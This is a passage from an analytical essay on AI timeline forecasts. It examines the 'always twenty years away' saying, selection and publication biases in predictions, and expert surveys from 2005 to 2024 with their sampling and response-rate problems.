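The word "always" makes the saying a claim about how predictions change over time, and failed predictions are a poor way to test that claim. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why with an invented example, simplified here. In each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict when AI will arrive. One says in 10 years, one says in 20 and one says in 30. AI has not arrived by the end of 2010.

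| Years ahead | All predictions | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 |

Ten-year predictions are a third of the total but half of the failures only because short predictions fail sooner. Forecasters' habits have stayed the same. The whole collection would look like the failures only if later forecasters preferred short dates. Nine new predictions, with six at 10 years, three at 20 and none at 30, would make the two match. Armstrong and Sotala found that failed predictions look like predictions as a whole, which suggests that old and new predictions differ, but only weakly, because there are just 15 failures.

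AI Impacts therefore compared predictions made before 2000 with later ones and found them similar. The shares of early and late predictors who expected human-level AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily happen by chance. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years until AI was expected was 0.13, close to the zero we would see if AI were always predicted to be twenty years away.

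However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the comparison covers a much shorter period than "always" suggests. The few older ones look different, as all six from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away. If each had an even chance of being below the overall median, the probability that all six would be is (½)⁶, or 1.6%. The pioneers who published dates were probably more optimistic than later forecasters.

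If forecasters kept predicting that human-level AI was the same number of years away, that would suggest they were ignoring what had happened in the meantime. It wouldn't prove they were, because under some reasonable assumptions a forecaster's predicted date should get later as time passes without human-level AI.

### Who says twenty years?

The 65 predictions come from a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 were by futurists who met in the 1990s on mailing lists about transhumanism and the technological singularity, or were in regular contact with people who did. The blogger Alexander Kruel collected 23 more in interviews in 2011 and 2012, with people as different as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

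The three groups add up to 46 forecasts. Muehlhauser gives the number of remaining forecasts as 29, which would make the total 75 and the three groups' share 61%. But he puts that share at "about 70%", which fits a total of 65 (46 is 71% of 65), so the 29 is probably a misprint for 19.

He thinks this may be because of the circles the searchers moved in. MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders had been active on the futurists' mailing lists. A search by people from machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

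AI Impacts divided the predictors by occupation, separating researchers who work specifically on AGI from other AI researchers. Armstrong later used the same groups to replace his faulty comparison of experts and non-experts, and Grace published his figures with her correction.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Their median date | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
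| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 41 | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

The percentages fit a total of 58 predictions, so they seem to include some from before 2000. Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured 10 to 25 years. But that 15-year window holds 36% of the predictions, the same share that he and Sotala had found in a ten-year window, so the cluster around twenty years is weaker in these figures than in the original ones.

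The groups differ more than the overall figures suggest. Counted from 2010, around when many of these people made their predictions, the median futurist expected AI in 20 years and the median AGI researcher in 23, but the median was 41 years for other AI researchers and 91 for everyone else. "Twenty years away" fairly summarizes the predictions of futurists and AGI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found that AGI researchers and other AI researchers differed by only about five years at the optimistic end but by at least sixty at the pessimistic end.

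### Two ways to get early dates

Part of this pattern could arise even if nobody reasoned badly. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect AI soon are more likely to make a career of it, and that the most optimistic of them are more likely to choose AGI. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* adds that people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish their predictions. To see how the two effects combine, suppose 300 equally well-informed students are split evenly between expecting AI soon, later and much later. If 30%, 20% and 10% of these groups go into AI, and a half, a quarter and a tenth of those later publish a date, then 15 of the 21 published dates will come from the group that expects AI soonest.

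| Expects AI in | Students | Go into AI | Publish a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| 40 years | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 60 years | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Average forecast | 40 years | 33 years | 27 years |

A third of the students expect human-level AI in 20 years, but 71% of the published predictions are for 20 years. Someone who reads only what researchers publish would think well-informed people largely agree on that figure.

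It is hard to say how large the first effect is. AI Impacts takes the gaps between the groups as a rough upper limit. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. But AGI researchers may also expect AI sooner because they know more about it, or because they underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people commonly do. The data can't separate these explanations, and the figure for everyone else is based on six people.

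The second effect has several causes. People write about what worries them, and AI in ten years is more worrying than AI in a hundred. They also tend to leave out what they don't expect to happen. AI Impacts imagines ten authors writing books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The other five will describe a world without AI, and nobody will count their books as predictions. Someone collecting predictions will therefore record five centred on the 2020s, although the middle of all ten views is about 2050.

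The original database had an avoidable form of the same flaw. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The collectors recorded a prediction for Kurzweil, who said yes, but none for Kapor. In another case, someone had apparently asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors recorded each "within 70 years" answer as a prediction of 70 years and left out the rest. If the question had said 40 years, they would have recorded predictions of 40 years instead.

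Surveys can help estimate the second effect, because respondents have not decided to publicise a date. AI Impacts compared survey answers with statements by similar people and put the difference at less than a decade. The individual comparisons vary a lot. One survey of technologists gave a median 23 years later than comparable statements, while the median for the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed was two years earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* recommends looking at AI researchers in general, since people who work directly on AGI are a more selected group. That reduces the first effect but can't remove it, because everyone surveyed has still chosen to work on AI.

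### What is left of the saying

The saying that human-level AI is always twenty years away roughly fits the predictions of AGI researchers and futurists from the 1990s to 2012. It does not fit those of most other people who gave dates, or of many AI researchers. Whether it held before the 1990s is largely unknown, because the database has few predictions from the 1970s and 1980s. The popular explanations for the saying have little support. The Maes-Garreau law failed both of its tests, and AI Impacts finds only weak evidence that people choose dates a fixed number of years away to avoid being proved wrong.

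Some recent public predictions are much shorter than twenty years. *2025 in ai predictions*, a collection of statements from that year, quotes the AI company Anthropic as expecting "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The journalist Kevin Roose thought that at least one company would claim to have built AGI by 2027, and probably in 2026 or 2027. The collection also includes the writer Daniel Jeffries's prediction that AI would not be doing any job a human can do within the next year or two. The MIRI database tended to miss predictions like his because they give only a period in which AI will not arrive.

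## What did the surveys of 2005 to 2017 find, and did it matter who was asked?

Surveys resumed in 2005, after the long gap that followed Michie's poll. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists nine from 2005 to 2013, if the four groups that Müller and Bostrom polled count as one survey. Most were small and informal, and several organisers questioned the audience at their own conference. The table leaves out a 2011 poll for which AI Impacts gives no dates, and an informal survey by the economist Robin Hanson, who asked about past progress instead.

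| Survey | Who answered | Answers | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | Contributors to reports on emerging technologies, few of them in AI | 26 | Enough computing power and knowledge to build machines functionally equivalent to the brain | 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | Audience at a Dartmouth College conference | 123 | Machines that can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 |
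| Klein, 2007 | "Friends" of a futurist, online | 888 | AI that surpasses human-level intelligence | Between 2030 and 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | Participants in a conference on AGI | 21 | AI that passes the Turing test | 2040 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | Participants in an Oxford conference on machine intelligence | 35 | Machines that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
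| Kruel, 2011–12 | Experts he approached by email | 20 | AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2035 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Two conference audiences, a Greek association and the most-cited AI authors | 170 | Machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |

### The small surveys

The AI@50 conference marked fifty years since the summer project that launched AI as a field. Its audience voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The organisers never published the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years", 50 chose "never", and 23 expected it within fifty years.

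This is by far the most sceptical result in the table, but it is unclear who the voters were. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes them as a handpicked group of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Muehlhauser's concerns that many voters were probably students and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. Another vote on the same day supports the second concern. Asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, 46% of 110 voters said within fifty years, and only 14% said never. Someone who thinks a machine could simulate thought but could never be conscious might well have been sceptical in the first vote but not in this one.

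About half of the respondents to Bruce Klein's survey expected AI to surpass human intelligence before 2050. Klein collected more answers than all the other organisers in the table combined, but the large sample is little help because nobody knows what group it represents. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* identifies the respondents only as "friends" of an unspecified kind.

The AGI-09 survey describes its respondents well, but there were only 21 of them. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and all but four said they were actively doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* points out that people at such a conference are probably much more optimistic than most about when human-level AI will arrive. The respondents gave a 50% chance of an AI that solves problems like a third-grade schoolchild by 2030, one that passes the Turing test by 2040 and one that does Nobel-quality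 science by 2045. They disagreed about the order, though, and one thought Nobel-quality work would be easier than the Turing test because a machine has to hide its superior abilities to pass as a person. The organisers told people who asked about the Turing test to imagine an hour-long conversation, since a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks.

Respondents also considered what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year (mistyped as $1 billion on some forms). This changed their predicted dates by only a few years. Several thought that so much money would slow the work down, because researchers would turn to fundraising and administration. Goertzel and colleagues note that these respondents stood to gain from the money, so their doubts were probably sincere.

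For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom polled the audience at a conference their own institute held in Oxford. About 41% responded. Their median date was 2050, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the group was self-selected and that some people had come together and presumably thought alike. They found no significant differences between philosophers, AI researchers and others on questions such as who would build the first human-level machine or how it would turn out. But the sample included only six philosophers and eight people from AI and robotics, so only a very large difference would have shown up.

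Only 20 of the 37 people Kruel interviewed gave a full set of dates, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Their median of 2035 is the earliest in the table. The MIRI database also includes data from these interviews. Kruel's definition of human-level AI was narrower than most. It covered four technical fields, allowed the AI to be better at some than at others, and required no social skills. He also told interviewees to assume favourable political and economic conditions.

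### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom thought the earlier polls too small and too specialised. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent the same questionnaire to four groups:

- PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most did no technical work, and many distrusted claims of easy progress.
- AGI: participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI in December 2012. Most did technical work and wanted the field to return to the goal of general intelligence.
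- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- TOP100: the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, who were older than the average academic and often American.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
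| EETN | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Müller and Bostrom counted a respondent's answer once for each group the respondent belonged to, so the 170 answers may have come from slightly fewer than 170 people.

The combined median of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050, so the median of their 98 answers combined must also fall in that range. Including the AGI group therefore made the combined median eight to ten years earlier.

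The AGI group's 50% date is ten years earlier than that of the most-cited researchers, but its 10% date is only two years earlier and its 90% date is five years earlier. Even the ten-year difference may be less reliable than it looks, because people tend to answer in round decades, as Sandberg and Bostrom had noticed in their own survey. A few respondents who choose 2050 instead of 2040 can therefore move a small group's median by ten years. The mean 50% dates are almost identical, at 2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for the most-cited researchers, although a few very late answers have a large effect on both.

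Some later summaries obscure the difference. The AI Impacts list of surveys and the notes in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* both give the most-cited researchers' dates as 2022, 2040 and 2075, but those are the dates for all four groups combined. A reader of either would think that leading researchers gave the same 10% and 50% dates as the AGI enthusiasts.

The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow HLMI. The AGI group gave a median probability of 90% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years after it, while the most-cited researchers gave 50%.

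No machine could do most human professions by 2022, the combined 10% date. The typical respondent expected this, having put the chance of such a machine by then at 10%.

### Who was invited, and who replied

A survey's sample can mislead because of who was invited or who replied. If the organisers invite only people at an AGI conference, the answers will be poor evidence of what AI researchers in general think, even if everyone replies. The same is true if they invite every AI researcher but mainly the enthusiasts reply. Reminders may reduce this second problem, but they can't fix a narrow invitation list.

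Both effects appear in Müller and Bostrom's figures. They sent a fifth of their invitations to people from the AGI conferences, though AGI enthusiasts made up a far smaller share of the field. Those people replied at twice the overall rate and supplied 42% of the answers. Members of the Greek association received 46% of the invitations but supplied only 15% of the answers.

| Group | Share of invitations | Share of answers |
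|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 16% | 25% |
| AGI | 20% | 42% |
| EETN | 46% | 15% |
| TOP100 | 18% | 17% |

A low response rate also leaves a group's own median uncertain. In the AGI group, 39 of 111 people did not reply. If all 39 would have given earlier dates than every respondent, the group's true median would be the 17th-earliest of the 72 answers. If all 39 would have given later dates, it would be the 56th. The true median therefore lies in roughly the middle half of the answers. The replies from the most-cited researchers don't limit their group's median in this way, because 71 of the 100 did not reply. If those 71 all expected HLMI after 2200 or never, the group's median would also be after 2200 or never, whatever the 29 respondents said.

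Sceptics may have stayed away. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their invitation that the results would appear in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Kruel's email, reproduced in *XiXiDu’s AI Risk Interview Series*, had the subject line "Questions regarding possible risks from artificial intelligence". Researchers who thought the subject silly could easily have ignored either message. Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI methods and a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, refused to fill in the questionnaire, calling it "biased" and "a waste of time".

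Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether the people who had not replied were more sceptical than those who had. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the most-cited researchers, and urged them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two from the most-cited group gave a median 50% date for HLMI 25 years before their group's. The one from PT-AI gave a date 55 years after that group's median, though nine years before its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no evidence that non-respondents were more sceptical, but three answers are too few to show much. The 25 who still did not reply may have the strongest objections.

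Muehlhauser suspected that sampling bias made such surveys nearly useless. That seems too harsh for the effect of the AGI group, which readers can estimate from the published table at about a decade. It is fairer for the effect of non-response, which nobody measured.

### Did AGI enthusiasts pull the date forward?

Two AI researchers set out to check Müller and Bostrom's result with different samples. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni wrote to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a group of senior researchers, and 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Superintelligence here meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, a much higher standard than HLMI. Someone who expected HLMI in 2040 and superintelligence a decade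 later would have chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's poll does not contradict the earlier one.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, made a closer comparison. He objected that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were leading AI experts and that the largest group came from AGI, where people were likely to expect an early arrival. Using the same definition of HLMI and the same three probabilities, he surveyed authors from two leading AI conferences, robotics experts, and readers of *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public.

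| Group | Answers | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of *The Conversation* | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh's AI experts put the 50% date 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents did. The later date is surprising after four more years of progress, since Walsh had thought that recent successes in deep learning might bring the date forward. His readers gave 2039, which was much closer to the earlier survey's date than his experts' answer was.

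The absence of AGI enthusiasts explains less than half of the 21-year gap. Without the AGI group, Müller and Bostrom's median would have been between 2048 and 2050, which still leaves a gap of at least 11 years. The most-cited researchers, who were the closest match to Walsh's AI experts, had predicted 2050.

Some of the rest may come from the questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000. Walsh offered 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and estimated the median by drawing a straight line between the two nearest dates on offer. If a share *a* of the group had answered 2050 or earlier and a share *b* had answered 2075 or earlier, the median is

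2050 + 25 × (50% − a) / (b − a)

The middle AI expert ticked 2075, which the calculation converts to a median of 2061. It assumes that people ticked the first date by which they expected the probability to be reached. If they ticked the nearest date instead, someone who expected it in 2060 would have ticked 2050, and the same answers would imply a median of about 2073. The 90% dates are even less reliable, because both are later than 2100, the last year on the form, and Walsh does not explain how he arrived at them.

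His respondents had also just sorted 70 occupations by whether machines were likely to take them over within two decades. The AI experts judged an average of 31 to be at risk, the robotics experts 29 and the readers nearly 37. People who named fewer occupations tended to give later dates for HLMI. Both answers may reflect the same view of AI, or sorting a list of difficult jobs may have made machines that can do "most human professions" seem further away.

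Walsh gives no response rates, so it is harder to judge who replied to his survey than to Müller and Bostrom's. He sent questionnaires to robotics experts until at least 100 had answered. The readers he surveyed had chosen to open an article about a poker program's victory over top players, which ended with an invitation to take part. They were also unusually well educated and well paid, so they are a poor guide to what the public expected.

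Non-experts gave both early and late dates. Bainbridge's contributors, few of whom worked in AI, gave the latest median in any of these surveys, and the few outsiders in the MIRI database also gave late dates. Walsh's readers and Klein's friends gave much earlier ones. Outsiders' dates are hard to predict without knowing how the organisers found them.

### Which of these surveys can be compared?

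Comparisons are safest between groups within one survey, since everyone answered the same questions at nearly the same time. This applies to Müller and Bostrom's four groups and to Walsh's three, with allowance for who replied. The 10% and 50% dates can also reasonably be compared across the two surveys, because the definition is the same, but differences of about a decade could come from the choice of years on the form.

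The AGI-09 respondents and Müller and Bostrom's AGI group came from similar conferences three years apart. Both gave 2040, the first for passing a Turing test and the second for a machine able to do most professions. Müller and Bostrom thought such a machine would very likely pass a Turing test too, so the later group gave the same date for something at least as hard. This is only weak evidence that AGI researchers had become more optimistic, because the earlier group had 21 people. Sandberg and Bostrom's survey used nearly the same question format as Müller and Bostrom's, but it asked about virtually all cognitive tasks instead of most professions. One would expect a later date for the broader target, whoever answered.

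Bainbridge, Klein and the AI@50 organisers asked for a date without specifying a probability, as Michie seems to have done, so their medians don't belong in the same series as the 50% dates. Kruel's date of 2035 doesn't either, because he asked about a narrower target.

Hanson's survey is the hardest to compare with the others. He asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own specialities had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. Around half said 5% to 10%, and among those whose field had not already reached human level, only one said 10% or more. At 10% every 20 years, the whole distance takes 200 years. AI Impacts notes that people may know more about their field's past than about its future, which would favour Hanson's method, but estimating what percentage of an unknown distance a field has covered is also guesswork. The calculation also assumes a constant pace, although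 only one of the six experts who commented on this thought progress was speeding up.

The AI Impacts survey of 2016 produced a median of 2061, as did the AI experts in Walsh's survey a few months later. The matching dates can mislead, because the AI Impacts respondents were predicting the stronger version of HLMI and Walsh's experts were predicting the weaker one.

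## How have the answers of published AI researchers moved since 2016?

AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers four times, in nearly the same words, when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Each survey defined HLMI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date barely moved between 2016 and 2022. It then fell by 13 years in about fourteen months, and by another five years as of December 2024.

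### The four rounds

In each round, the team collected names from recent papers at leading AI venues, searched for email addresses and wrote to the authors individually. The 2016 and 2022 rounds both covered NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2022 the team invited only a random half of the authors, because another survey team was using the other half of the addresses.

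In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It also offered $50 to one pilot group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another. The paid group had a much higher response rate, so the team offered everyone the $50.

| Round | When | Venues | Invitations | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | 2 | — | 352 | Above 15% |
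| 2022 | June–August 2022 | 2 (half of the authors) | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 6 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 6 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes the 2016 response rate as somewhat higher than the 2023 rate. The number of invitations for 2022 is calculated from the number of replies and the response rate. The 2023 rate of 15% leaves out 1,607 addresses that did not work. Including them would lower it to 14%, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with 2024. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's news report, not from AI Impacts' own paper. According to Portfolio, the team found that it had invited some people by mistake, and it analysed only 1,580 of the 2,052 replies.

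Not everyone who took part received the HLMI question, so fewer answers lie behind the dates:

| Round | Answers on HLMI | 10% date | Years ahead | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 9 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 7 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 4 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | — | — | — | 2042 | 18 |

Portfolio gives no 10% date for 2024. It gives the median date for 2022 as 2059, the figure AI Impacts first published. Grace and colleagues note in their preprint that small changes to the team's code and data cleaning later shifted the date to 2060.

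The 2023 respondents put the median date for human-level AI 14 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had, but they put the 10% date two years later.

The median forecast for HLMI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but even this reflects slightly more optimism. If the 2016 respondents had learned only that HLMI had not arrived by 2022, their median should have moved later, because some of the early dates they had considered possible had passed. A gamma curve through their 10% and 50% dates gives about a 6% chance of arrival by 2022. Removing that 6% and rescaling the rest moves the median to about 2064 or 2065, four or five years later than the 2022 respondents' answer.

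The wait that researchers forecast fell from 45 years to 18, which does not fit the saying that human-level AI is always twenty years away. But the last two figures, 24 and 18 years, are within the range of 15 to 25 years that, as Sarma and colleagues note, forecasters tend to give for AGI whenever they are asked. If researchers still put HLMI about 18 years away in 2030, sceptics will have a stronger case than they have now.

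### How far apart are the individual answers?

Respondents disagreed widely in both 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues plotted a random sample of individual curves behind each year's average to show the range. The confidence interval around the average is narrower for 2023 only because almost four times as many people answered, not because they agreed more.

The team also asked 671 people how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much". The 10% seems low given how widely the forecasts varied, so some respondents probably didn't realise how unusual their own were.

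Little in a researcher's background predicts when they expect HLMI. In 2023, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys showed a similar pattern. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citations or time in the field, but they compared groups of only 36 to 65 people, so they could have missed a difference of several years. The format of the question mattered more than any of these factors. The median forecast was 17 years away for people given the fixed-probabilities question and 34 for those given the fixed-years question.

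### Did people change their minds, or did different people answer?

Each round has a new set of authors as respondents, so a change in the median date could mean that individuals changed their minds or that people with different views entered the field. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others provides the only direct evidence on this.

Zhang's team wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 524 (20%) replied. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives a median date of 2060, based on 289 usable forecasts. This is close to AI Impacts' dates of 2061 and 2060, but the team used a different target. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, but they did not have to be cheaper.

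Zhang's team had also changed the calculation. AI Impacts averages all the respondents' curves, while Zhang's team drew a single gamma curve from the respondents' median shape and scale parameters. The team chose this method partly because extreme answers affect it less. When the team applied it to the 2016 answers, the median date was 2058 instead of 2061.

By this method, the predicted date was 2058 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2019 survey, which is not a significant difference. But the 2019 respondents were predicting an easier target, so they should have given an earlier date if their views were the same. They may have expected slightly slower progress than the 2016 group did.

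Zhang's team also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, using the original definition of HLMI. Of the 84 who replied, the team could match 49 to their earlier answers in the same question format. As far as the team knew, nobody had surveyed the same people again in AI forecasting before.

The panel's median date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, so in just over three years it went from 46 years away to 57. With only 49 people, the change is not statistically significant and is weak evidence that they now expected HLMI later. Still, it is no evidence that the 2016 respondents were moving towards earlier dates while newcomers' later dates kept the average steady.

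The panel underrepresented 2016 respondents who had studied in Asia. Of the people who replied, 14% had done their undergraduate degree there, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. People who studied in Asia tend to give earlier dates, so both of the panel's dates are probably later than the whole group's would have been.

Grace and colleagues report no such panel for 2022 and 2023, when the larger change took place. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had started in it after the 2016 round. But newcomers and veterans did not give significantly different dates in 2023, so turnover among respondents is unlikely to have made the median predicted date earlier on its own.

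### Why did the date jump in 2023?

In 2023, the median HLMI dates for respondents from the two original conferences and from the four new venues were about three months apart, so the added venues did not cause the jump.

A change in where respondents had studied could not have caused the whole shift either. Those who had studied in Asia put HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so even going from a sample with none of them to a sample of only them would have moved the date by only about 11 years. The effect of dropouts is harder to assess. About 27% of the people who began the 2022 questionnaire abandoned it, compared with 5% in 2023, and Grace and colleagues do not estimate how this affected the dates.

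The change is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues compared the fixed-probabilities answers from the two years using a test that trims extreme values. The average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. If the 2023 result had been a fluke, the date would probably have moved later in 2024, but it moved earlier again.

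So researchers probably did come to expect HLMI sooner. Between the two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google released Bard, and Anthropic released its first two Claude models. Many researchers also signed open letters about the risks of AI, and governments began to consider regulation. Respondents could have been reacting to the new systems, to the change in public discussion, or to both.

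The forecasts for specific tasks help separate these explanations. If researchers had seen evidence of faster progress, they should have moved those dates earlier too. The team asked about 32 tasks in both years, including folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel and winning the World Series of Poker. The median dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier.

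For most individual tasks, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. In the fixed-probabilities answers, the predicted wait became significantly shorter for seven of the 32 tasks and significantly longer for none. The largest reduction, six years, was for writing a bestselling novel. The seven also included transcribing speech, translating speech and answering open-ended questions, abilities that recent language and speech models had made more visible. Another was building a robot that could outrun the fastest people over five kilometres, an ability about which chatbots provide little evidence.

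The difference between a one-year shift for the tasks and a 13-year shift for HLMI comes partly from how far away the events were. Suppose a typical task was expected in eight years as of 2023. If its date had moved one year earlier over fourteen months, it was a little over ten years away in 2022, so the wait fell by about a fifth. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or by more than a third. In proportional terms, the HLMI forecast still moved more than the task forecasts, but less than twice as much.

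Researchers' reports of progress in their own areas changed little. The share who said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared, 15 had later forecast dates in 2023 than in 2016 and three had earlier ones, although the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier.

The 2019 survey had found almost the opposite pattern. Zhang's respondents moved many task dates earlier, including the date for writing a bestselling novel from 2059 to 2034, but left the date for human-level AI where it was. The two teams combined the answers differently, which may explain some of the difference. But the date for human-level AI did not follow the dates for particular tasks in either comparison, so researchers do not seem to base their predictions for human-level AI on when they expect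 machines to do each task.

It seems more likely that respondents revised a general impression. Only 7.6% said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and people who have rarely considered a question may change their answer a lot after using one impressive product. They could still have been right to do so, because a single program that writes essays, code and poetry is evidence that one method can work across many tasks, which a list of separate tasks would not capture well. The 13-year change is therefore good evidence that opinion shifted, but weaker evidence that researchers had detailed reasons for it.

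The team also asked respondents how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. Extending that progress at a constant pace, a method similar to Hanson's, gave a median of 19 years to reach human level. That is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI directly, and far below the roughly 200 years implied by the answers of Hanson's much smaller group. But nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do every task, so the agreement between 19 and 24 may be a coincidence.

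### Does the low response rate matter?

Critics of the series often point out that most invited researchers never reply. In its FAQ, AI Impacts answers that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a 4% response rate.

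That answers the criticism that the team did its work badly, but it doesn't show that the people who replied think like those who didn't, since other large surveys may be biased too. AI Impacts has better evidence on this point. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so recipients had little reason to accept or refuse because of their views on human-level AI. The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied in 2023 and 589 who had not.

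Respondents were less likely than non-respondents to be women or to work in industry, and people with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate. Most of these characteristics had no significant connection with HLMI dates. The exception was again education in Asia. Researchers who had studied there gave dates 11 years earlier and replied at 84% of the average rate. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose region the team reports, and would have made up about 46% if they had replied at the average rate. That increase would make the median date less than a year earlier.

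Enthusiasts could also have replied more often than others. The most obvious candidates are the 7.6% who had thought a great deal about the timing of HLMI. Even if all of them had been certain that HLMI would arrive immediately, removing them would make the median date only about three years later. This estimate relies on the simple curve used earlier for three imaginary respondents, which, with a median of 24 years, fits both the 10% and the 50% dates of the 2023 forecast.

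Non-respondents may still differ from respondents in opinions that nobody measured, which could bias the results. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they refused. Only 12 of what AI Impacts describes as tens of thousands did so, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from this kind of research. Twelve volunteers are too few to support any estimate. AI Impacts takes their answers as a hint that about a tenth of non-respondents might refuse because of their views, but doubts that the share is so high.

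Most of AI Impacts' defence concerns another result, the 5% median probability that respondents gave to human extinction or a similar disaster. AI Impacts showed that the median stays at 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, but did not report the same check for the HLMI dates in its FAQ.

A bias in who replies distorts the trend only if it changes between surveys. If the people who reply always give dates five years too early, the movement between surveys will still be correct. The response rates of 2022 and 2023 were similar, so the 13-year jump is unlikely to be due to a change in this bias. Such a change is harder to rule out for the five-year shift in 2024, because the response rate fell by about a third and the team had to discard almost a quarter of the replies.

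### The missing researchers from frontier labs

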